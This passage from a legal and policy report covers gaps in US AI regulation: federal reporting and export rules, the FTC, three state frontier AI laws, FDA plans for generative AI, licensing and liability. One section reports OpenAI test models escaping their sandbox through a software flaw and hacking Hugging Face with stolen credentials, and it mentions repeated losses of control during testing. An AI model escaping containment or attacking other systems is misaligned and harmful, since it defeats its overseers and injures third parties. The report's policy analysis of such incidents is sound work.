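Section 705 only lets the government require information, so Commerce could not have used it to order changes to a model that a report showed to be dangerous. A company might also have argued that regular reports on a commercial chatbot have too little to do with defense production. The government had a decent answer, since the military increasingly depends on commercial AI and needs to know whether it is reliable and secure. No court considered the argument, and after *Loper Bright* a judge would have decided it without deferring to the government's reading of the statute.

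In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to require the reports every quarter. A company would have told the department whether it had trained a model above the threshold or planned to within six months, and would then have answered detailed questions. Commerce had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

The revocation did not change the statute, so another President could order similar reports as long as Congress keeps renewing section 705. Biden's compute threshold has also survived in state law. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that the Illinois threshold mirrors the one in his order.

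### Export controls on model weights

Commerce has a much stronger power over exports. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can require a license to send sensitive technology abroad, and it can refuse to grant one. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the department used this power on model weights for the first time. Its "AI diffusion" rule required a license to export a model's unpublished weights to most countries if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

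Export law is a poor substitute for safety regulation, though, because it depends on where the weights go. The rule would have had no effect on a company that trained a dangerous model in California, tested it carelessly and sold access to it from American servers. It also exempted models with published weights, since export controls generally don't apply to published technology.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to start complying, and told officials not to enforce it. The 2018 statute still allows Commerce to write another one.

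### What federal evaluators can do

The federal government tests advanced models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards but has no regulatory power over AI developers. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

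The evaluators can study only what a developer agrees to show them. They can tell the developer about a weakness, but can't order it to fix the weakness, delay a release or hand over a model it is using internally. These agreements are useful because government experts know things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies don't, but a developer with something to hide can decline to sign one.

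### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest authority of any federal agency over AI companies, because its statute covers conduct in nearly every industry. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

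Congress exempted several kinds of business from the FTC's authority, including banks, airlines, and common carriers such as telephone companies when they act as carriers. The FTC also generally lacks authority over true nonprofits. The nonprofit exemption matters less for AI than it once seemed to, because even OpenAI, which is controlled by a nonprofit foundation, does business through a for-profit corporation.

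The FTC has used these powers on chatbots mainly when a company made a specific promise. In February 2025 it finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand special reports without first suspecting a violation. In principle the FTC could send similar orders to developers about how they train and contain their most powerful models, requiring them to provide information that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can only request.

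The FTC has also retreated. In 2024 it banned Rytr from selling an AI tool that wrote customer reviews, on the theory that users could easily post its output as fake reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership and citing the President's AI policy, it canceled that order, saying that the possibility of misuse was not enough to make the tool illegal. The new position is reasonable for a writing tool, but it makes it harder for the FTC to treat a general-purpose model as unlawful because of what someone might do with it.

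Even when the FTC wins a case, it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. It has even less power over an unreleased model, because it must show that the company deceived or injured consumers.

### Three state laws that regulate the developer

California was the first state to regulate developers of general-purpose models based on the computing used to train them. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The computing for later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. The developer must publish the model's intended uses,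 but its duties under the law don't depend on them.

Every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, publish basic information when it releases a model, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

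Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which has to cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights. They must send the state summaries of any assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law protects employees responsible for handling safety incidents who report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

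| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Mostly January 1, 2027 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
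| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to block a release | No | No | No |

In all three states, a developer has to report an incident sooner, usually within 24 hours, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois attorney general enforces that state's law and that injured people can't sue under it. California also leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

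The laws apply to developers based outside the state if people in the state can use their models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold today, but the firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold is a crude measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing. California's lawmakers acknowledged in the bill that smaller models might one day need regulation too.

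### What the state laws leave out

None of the three laws sets a standard that a model must meet. The California State Assembly wrote in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. A developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, but a weak explanation can satisfy the law.

The duty to follow one's own framework is more demanding, but it gives companies a reason to be vague, because the less they promise, the less they can be penalized for breaking. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, OpenAI could owe a penalty because its framework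 specifically promised these assessments, while a company that had never promised them might owe nothing.

California also gave its officials no routine way to check what developers tell them. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the state will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois improves on this with its audits. The auditor has access to unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer. But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, so a developer with a lax framework could pass even if its model is dangerous.

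Illinois comes closest to requiring a license. In the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which covers matters such as the company's owners and contact people. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The state agency that receives the statement cannot reject it on the grounds that the model is unsafe.

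FDA can refuse to authorize a high-risk medical device until its maker proves that it is safe and effective. Under the state laws, a developer can report that its model might help someone build a biological weapon and release the model the same day, provided that its framework allows this and its statements are accurate. The regulator that receives the report can't stop the release, though other laws might.

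### Federal efforts to override the states

AI companies and their allies in Washington argue that developers shouldn't have to follow different rules in each state. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium.

In December 2025 President Trump tried to act without Congress by signing an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. In the order he also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states and asked the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission to look for ways to override state rules. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with a federal law or the Constitution. That is difficult when Congress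 has passed no law on frontier models. Illinois enacted SB 315 seven months after the order.

Congress could still override the states, and SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that does. California can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own. The version of the Illinois bill that passed the Senate would allow a federal substitute only if it included independent audits.

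Two members of Congress, one from each party, have circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have the federal government license the organizations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). Whether Congress overrides the state laws matters less than what it replaces them with. Overriding them without a replacement would free developers from the only American duties that now apply to a model before anyone uses it.

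### A test case: the attack on Hugging Face

The internal test that led to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face measured how well several OpenAI models could hack. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. They ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service for downloading software packages.

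The models found an unknown flaw in that service, used it to break into other OpenAI machines, and eventually reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials (KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the attack, and reported it to local police before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

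**Who had to be told?** California's was the only one of the three state laws in force. Its definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

| Kind of incident | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | An autonomous cyberattack, but no known harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
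| Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The law's exclusion for safety evaluations probably didn't apply to OpenAI's test, although KQED reports that the law excludes that kind of evaluation. The exclusion appears only in the fourth part and covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking.

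The fourth part also requires a "deceptive" technique and a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The models certainly got around OpenAI's controls, but exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously deceptive, and OpenAI could dispute that the escape showed such a risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the attack below the reporting threshold.

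As the state read SB 53, OpenAI therefore had no duty to report what its agents had done. If the agents had taken people's personal information, data breach laws might have required Hugging Face, the victim, to notify those people. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on July 21 and told Bloomberg that it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities. It also told the EU's AI Office about the attack.

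The two newer laws might not have changed this. Illinois copied California's four-part definition, so its 72-hour deadline would have applied only if the attack met that definition. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, says the legislature's version would have required disclosure, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. "The law shouldn't give them a choice," he wrote in a post quoted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

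A high reporting threshold is partly justified, since models often misbehave in tests and regulators could be overwhelmed by trivial reports. But an attack on another company's live systems is not trivial, and voluntary disclosure has been uneven. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited weeks to disclose the hijacking by its agents. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for such incidents during training and testing, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before.

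The Justice Department enforces the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state would probably violate that law if it attacked Hugging Face the way OpenAI's models did. But prosecutors generally have to prove that a person intended the unauthorized access. OpenAI's staff told the models to hack inside a test, and there is no sign that anyone wanted them to attack Hugging Face. The law doesn't make it a crime to contain a model carelessly.

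The FTC could argue that OpenAI misled customers about its safeguards. An unfairness case would be more novel, because the immediate victim was another company, not a consumer who had bought something from OpenAI. Hugging Face could sue for its own losses, but it could also settle or cooperate, and OpenAI says the two companies are investigating the attack together.

State attorneys general acted first, using laws that don't mention AI. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general warned OpenAI to preserve its records and said it might have broken state and federal consumer laws, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. They also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack, but a letter can't compel a company to do that. Alabama later opened its own investigation under its consumer protection law, according to Insurance Journal's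 *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces this problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

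If Bonta wins, a court could use these general laws to control how OpenAI tests its models, which no regulator can do under SB 53. That outcome is far from certain. The claim about misleading statements depends on what OpenAI promised, so it would be little help against a developer that had promised nothing. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on promises, but a judge would have to accept that careless testing of AI models can be a public nuisance.

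The investigation has already produced some information that the reporting law did not. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says the company has refused to give detailed information about all of those incidents, and a judge may now have to decide how much it must hand over.

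## How could lawmakers close the gaps, and at what cost?

Lawmakers could redefine regulated products by what they do, test AI systems for competence, license them as practitioners, let agencies claim authority over consequential systems outside their current statutes, or make it easier for injured people to sue. Each approach would cover different systems, and most need a new law.

| Remedy | What it would catch | What it would miss | New legislation? |
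|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating by function | Health chatbots whose makers disclaim medical use | Accidents during a developer's own tests | Yes |
| Competence tests | Weak products within FDA's authority | Products outside it | For some parts |
| Practitioner licenses | Software that takes over a professional's task | Software that only informs | Yes, in most states |
| A power to designate systems | Consequential systems in a field some agency covers | Models with no particular use | Yes |
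| Liability | Harm that a victim can trace and prove | Harm that nobody notices | Not always |

### Regulating by function

OpenAI can probably keep ordinary ChatGPT outside device law because it doesn't offer the chatbot for medical use. Congress could instead define a device by what it does and how its maker can reasonably expect people to use it. FDA couldn't make this change alone, because the statute says "intended" and a company may foresee a use without intending it.

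The obvious objection is that everyone can foresee people looking up symptoms in a search engine or a textbook. A statute could exclude both by requiring three things:

- The system draws a conclusion about a particular person from that person's information.
- It composes the conclusion itself and doesn't just point to someone else's.
- A mistake could cause serious harm.

A textbook fails the first condition, and an ordinary list of search results fails the second. A chatbot that reads a user's blood tests and suggests an insulin dose meets all three. An AI-written summary above the search results is harder to classify, because the user may have typed in their own symptoms. Lawmakers could exempt search engines, but that would give chatbot makers a reason to call their products search engines.

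A function test would also have a downside for users. Some companies would respond by making their chatbots refuse medical questions, including easy ones from people who can't afford a doctor.

The First Amendment limits such a law too. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it refused to treat professional speech as a general category that gets less protection, although states can still regulate professional conduct that happens to involve speech. Courts would almost certainly strike down a law that required a license to publish medical information.

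Personal advice is easier to regulate. *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) concerned a man who published investment newsletters after losing his registration as an adviser. The Supreme Court held that the securities statute didn't require him to register, because he gave every subscriber the same advice. Three Justices would have drawn a similar line under the Constitution, between publishing and personally handling a client's affairs. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a federal appeals court let the government require the seller of a trading program that issued buy and sell signals to register. The seller had told customers to follow the signals mechanically, so the court considered the signals more like commands to a machine than an exchange of ideas.

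A chatbot answer that names a dose is more like a trading signal than one that discusses several treatments. The Supreme Court has not decided whether either kind of answer is protected speech. A law requiring companies to prove that personalized advice is accurate would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than one banning chatbots from discussing a subject.

### Testing competence

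FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI concerns how to evaluate these products once they count as devices. The agency usually tests software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but it now thinks the range for generative AI "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Similarly, no exam can cover every patient a doctor will meet, so FDA is considering an approach modeled on how doctors qualify.

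It would first place each function on a grid. One axis measures how independently the software acts, and the other measures how much harm a wrong output could do, from limited to severe. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first axis:

| Level of activity | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | A risk score for a future heart attack |
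| Informational, action-directing | A strong recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Action-taking, with a professional supervising | Drafting orders that a doctor must approve |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Prescribing a drug without a doctor |

FDA would use the two axes together to rank risk. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank lower than starting clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke, even with similar supervision. Advice about chest pain or insulin can rank high even if it is "just information", according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). FDA would also judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the risk. Because a chatbot can drift from general information to instructions, FDA would look at realistic conversations as well as single answers.

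Next comes benchmarking, which means standardized tests outside patient care. FDA suggests ten elements and would choose among them according to the product's use and risk. Some of them measure:

- how quickly the software recognizes an emergency as a case develops
- whether it stays within its purpose when a user pleads with it or tries to trick it, without refusing too much
- whether it handles drug doses and unit conversions correctly
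- whether it gives consistent answers when someone rephrases the question
- how well it serves people with different dialects, accents and reading levels

The second of these would test for the weakness that Weissman and colleagues found when they pressed models to break their instructions.

A model can score well on benchmarks when tested alone and still fail to help people, as the randomized trial of chatbot users showed, so FDA would add "clinical confirmation". This could mean testing the software on past patients' data, running it alongside normal care with its output hidden, having actors play patients, asking clinicians to judge real cases, or conducting a prospective study. Actors may be a weak substitute for real patients because they already know which symptoms matter.

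FDA must also decide how well a product has to perform. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency might compare a product with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". A product that only matched the median would do worse than about half of clinicians. That could still be a large improvement for someone who has no clinician, but it might not be worthwhile for a hospital that already has good ones.

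The most consequential proposal is to accept more uncertainty before sale and monitor products more closely afterwards. Companies would repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, supports this approach because premarket studies can bankrupt a company before it earns anything and test only one version of a product. Its argument is strongest for software that changes often. But some patients would be exposed to errors that a premarket study could have caught, and the approach is worthwhile only if someone acts on what the monitoring finds.

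Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that FDA has said later data can make up for some premarket uncertainty but has been reluctant to accept this in practice. She thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal authority, while the premarket proposals seem to fit FDA's existing processes.

### Files on foundation models

Many medical products run on a model that another company built and can change at any time. FDA would evaluate the finished product, not the underlying model, so the product's maker needs information about the model that it may not have. FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily submit a confidential file, which could include the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and a promise to announce updates. A device maker could then refer to the file with the developer's permission.

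MedTech Dive quotes a lawyer who compares this with drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can give FDA its formula without revealing it to the drug company. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorize the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to prove its product is safe and effective.

The files would help FDA review products more thoroughly, but they wouldn't give it authority over a general-purpose model. FDA also acknowledges that developers have little reason to take part. A large hospital supplier might persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to file, but a small company probably couldn't.

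### What FDA left out, and what commenters want

Competence testing works much better together with a function test than alone, because a company that stays outside device law would never take the competence tests. FDA did not say which generative AI functions are devices. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI health tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that companies are waiting to see what FDA will require. If the competence tests are expensive, more companies may stay outside device law.

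FDA also did not say whether its ideas would need new legislation, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists as an unanswered question. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. Congress left the practice of medicine mostly to the states, and a company could argue that software that diagnoses and prescribes is practicing medicine. FDA could reply that the definition of a device covers anything intended for diagnosis or treatment, even if doctors used to do that work. FDA has the better argument on the text, but courts would not defer to its interpretation. Even if nobody sues, formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington, because FDA's guidance on other AI devices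 came several years after its 2019 discussion paper.

More than 500 comments arrived, with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The main disagreements are over where FDA's authority ends and who should be responsible for the software:

- **Business.** The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) wants FDA to decide whether a function is a device before applying the grid. It also wants tests of specific tasks, without any claim of general "competency", and opposes treating software as riskier just because patients use it.
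- **Doctors and hospitals.** Provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best able to evaluate their own products (Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The AMA, the largest American doctors' association, supports oversight based on risk.
- **Patients.** In an earlier FDA consultation, patients asked for stronger reporting after sale, while device companies preferred existing rules, as MedTech Dive reported. Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, told the same outlet in 2026 that it wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions even if nobody markets them for health.

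The Chamber is right that a risk grid can't replace the statutory definition. It also warns that sharp category lines encourage companies to design around them, which is how several of the gaps in current law arose. Its argument about patients is only partly convincing, because a doctor can correct a chatbot's summary that a patient brings to an appointment but isn't there when a patient changes a dose at home.

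The providers' position makes sense for flaws in the software itself, but less sense for local settings, such as a sepsis model's alert threshold, which a developer can't choose well without the hospital's help.

Separately from the FDA consultation, the AMA has asked lawmakers to clarify when AI tools count as medical devices, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA urges lawmakers to implement stronger safeguards for AI chatbots*. The FDA left that question open.

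### Licensing AI as a practitioner

States decide who may practice medicine, so they can regulate software that takes over a professional's work even if FDA does nothing. Utah has gone furthest. A 2024 law lets the state relax its own rules for a company that tests an AI product under agreed conditions. In January 2026 Utah announced that Doctronic, a health AI company, could use software to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each renewal. The program excluded injections and drugs for pain and ADHD. The announced terms required doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the software worked alone.

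Utah's arrangement resembles a medical license, although the state didn't give the software one. The software has a defined scope of practice and a supervised trial period. It costs patients little and spares them an appointment to renew a prescription for a drug they already take. But renewals are among the easier decisions in medicine, so success there wouldn't show that the software can diagnose a new illness.

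Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Software that decides whether a patient should continue treatment seems to be a medical device under FDA's reading of the law, and it doesn't qualify for the decision support exclusion if no professional reviews its decision. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI count as a prescriber under federal law if a state authorized it and FDA had cleared or approved it. Dividing authority this way seems sensible, since FDA knows more about testing products and states know more about professional practice.

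A license is a weaker safeguard for AI than for a doctor because an update can change the software after it is licensed. A faulty update can affect every patient on the same day, while a doctor's mistake usually harms one patient at a time. Regulators could license only one version for listed tasks and require a new test after any significant change. They could also inspect every decision the software has made, which is impossible with a human doctor. But few state medical boards have the staff for this work, and a company might have to satisfy 50 of them.

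Other states have restricted AI in therapy. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, but not to communicate therapeutically with clients. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada forbids companies to claim that their AI can provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they aren't human.

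These laws cover companies that openly offer AI therapy. Companion chatbots can have very similar conversations, and Illinois exempts self-help material that isn't presented as therapy. A company may therefore avoid these laws by changing its marketing, as it can under device law.

The bans may also keep people from using chatbots that could help them. In a 2025 randomized trial of 210 adults, symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more among people who used Therabot, a generative AI chatbot from Dartmouth, than among people on a waiting list. Researchers monitored the conversations for safety, so the result doesn't apply to unmonitored chatbots. The trial suggests that a state could require testing and supervision without banning the whole category.

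States that regulate AI therapy also risk free-speech challenges. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court sided with a Colorado counselor who challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors, because the ban restricted what she could say to clients. AI companies will probably cite the case. States can answer that Colorado targeted a particular viewpoint, whereas a licensing rule for AI therapy applies regardless of what the chatbot says.

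### Giving agencies a power to fill gaps

A general AI agency could cover systems that fit no existing field. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed one that could review the most dangerous algorithms before release. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar companies from deploying the most advanced models unless they joined a Department of Energy testing program. Under either approach, the government could regulate a general-purpose model before anyone puts it to a specific use, which sector agencies can't do.

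A new AI agency would need to understand medicine, hiring, lending and driving, or else repeat the work of agencies that already do. Congress would also have to define AI, and companies could dispute that definition as they now dispute the definition of "device". These objections are weaker if the agency deals only with the most powerful models and lends its technical staff to other agencies.

In *A Comprehensive and Distributed Approach to AI Regulation* (2023), Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, proposed regulating AI through existing agencies. Congress would let an agency designate an algorithmic system as critical if the system met criteria in the statute. The agency could then demand data and technical records from the company and set rules for that kind of system. Under such a law, Medicare's regulators might test a program like nH Predict, and employment regulators might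 inspect Workday's software without first proving that Workday is an employer's agent.

Engler's plan would work best for automated decisions about individuals in fields that an agency already oversees. It would do little about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, because no sector agency oversees a developer's internal tests.

Congress would set the agency's jurisdiction by writing the criteria and expressly granting the power, as the major questions doctrine requires. That addresses the objection that an agency shouldn't choose its own jurisdiction. The Cures Act already includes a narrower version of this power, which lets the Health Secretary bring excluded software back under device law.

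The greater danger is that agencies wouldn't use the power. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let a council of regulators designate large nonbank financial companies for stricter oversight. The council designated four, but one, MetLife, persuaded a judge to cancel its designation in 2016, and by late 2018 the council had released the other three. Congress could reduce this risk by setting deadlines for agencies to review certain systems, though it can't guarantee that the agencies will act.

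### Liability

Courts can extend liability to AI without a new statute, and one court has begun to do so. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

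Whether an app is a product matters because the seller of a defective product can be liable without having been careless. Earlier courts were less willing to apply this rule to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book weren't a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another court held that a program that scored the risk of releasing defendants before trial wasn't a product either.

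The distinction in *Garcia* may not help someone who follows bad medical advice. A missing age check is clearly part of a design, but a wrong dose could count either as a design flaw or as an idea, like the error in the mushroom book. No appeals court will decide the question in *Garcia*, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law.

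Liability can apply to every kind of AI, but a court can't examine a product in advance or act on harm that nobody notices. A small company may also have no money to pay its victims. Lawmakers could require companies to carry insurance, which would also give insurers a reason to ask for test results. Utah's experiment in effect has such a requirement, since Doctronic must carry malpractice insurance.

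Premarket review can also limit liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that FDA's premarket approval of a high-risk device blocks most state lawsuits over its safety. Companies whose devices go through the less demanding 510(k) clearance generally don't get that protection. If Congress puts AI products through the strictest review, it should decide whether patients keep the right to sue.

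### The case for leaving some gaps open

Regulation can keep useful products from patients. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern found that the first high-risk medical device of a new type took about seven months (34%) longer to get approval than later ones. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, and approval went faster once FDA had published clear guidelines. Small companies were also less likely to be first. For generative AI, this suggests that some of the delay comes from FDA's uncertainty about what to require, which FDA could reduce without lowering its standards.

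In *Regulating the Innovators*, economist Parker Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved types of medical device into a lower risk class. He found more new products, more companies and lower prices, with no measurable increase in serious injuries or deaths. Safety improved for some devices, perhaps because companies with less FDA review faced more lawsuits.

This is good evidence against reviewing everything, but it has limits for AI. FDA chose those devices after years of experience with them, but it has little with generative AI. Rogers's explanation also depends on injured people being able to sue, which is uncertain for software until courts agree on whether it is a product. And injury reports would miss many of the mistakes diagnostic software makes.

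The cost of closing a gap also depends on how many products fall into it. FDA's laboratory rule would have cost billions of dollars, largely because it covered so many tests. A similar rule for every health app would burden many products that could do little harm. Lawmakers can reasonably leave a gap open where users can easily check a result and a mistake is easy to correct, as with an exercise planner or an appointment scheduler.

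For the uncertain cases, Congress could require companies to register consequential AI systems, publish their test results and report serious injuries, but let them sell those systems without prior approval. Makers of low-risk medical devices already have similar duties. Reporting wouldn't prevent the first injuries, and companies would still argue about which systems count as consequential. But regulators would learn which products people rely on and where they fail, and could reserve premarket review for the ones that need it.
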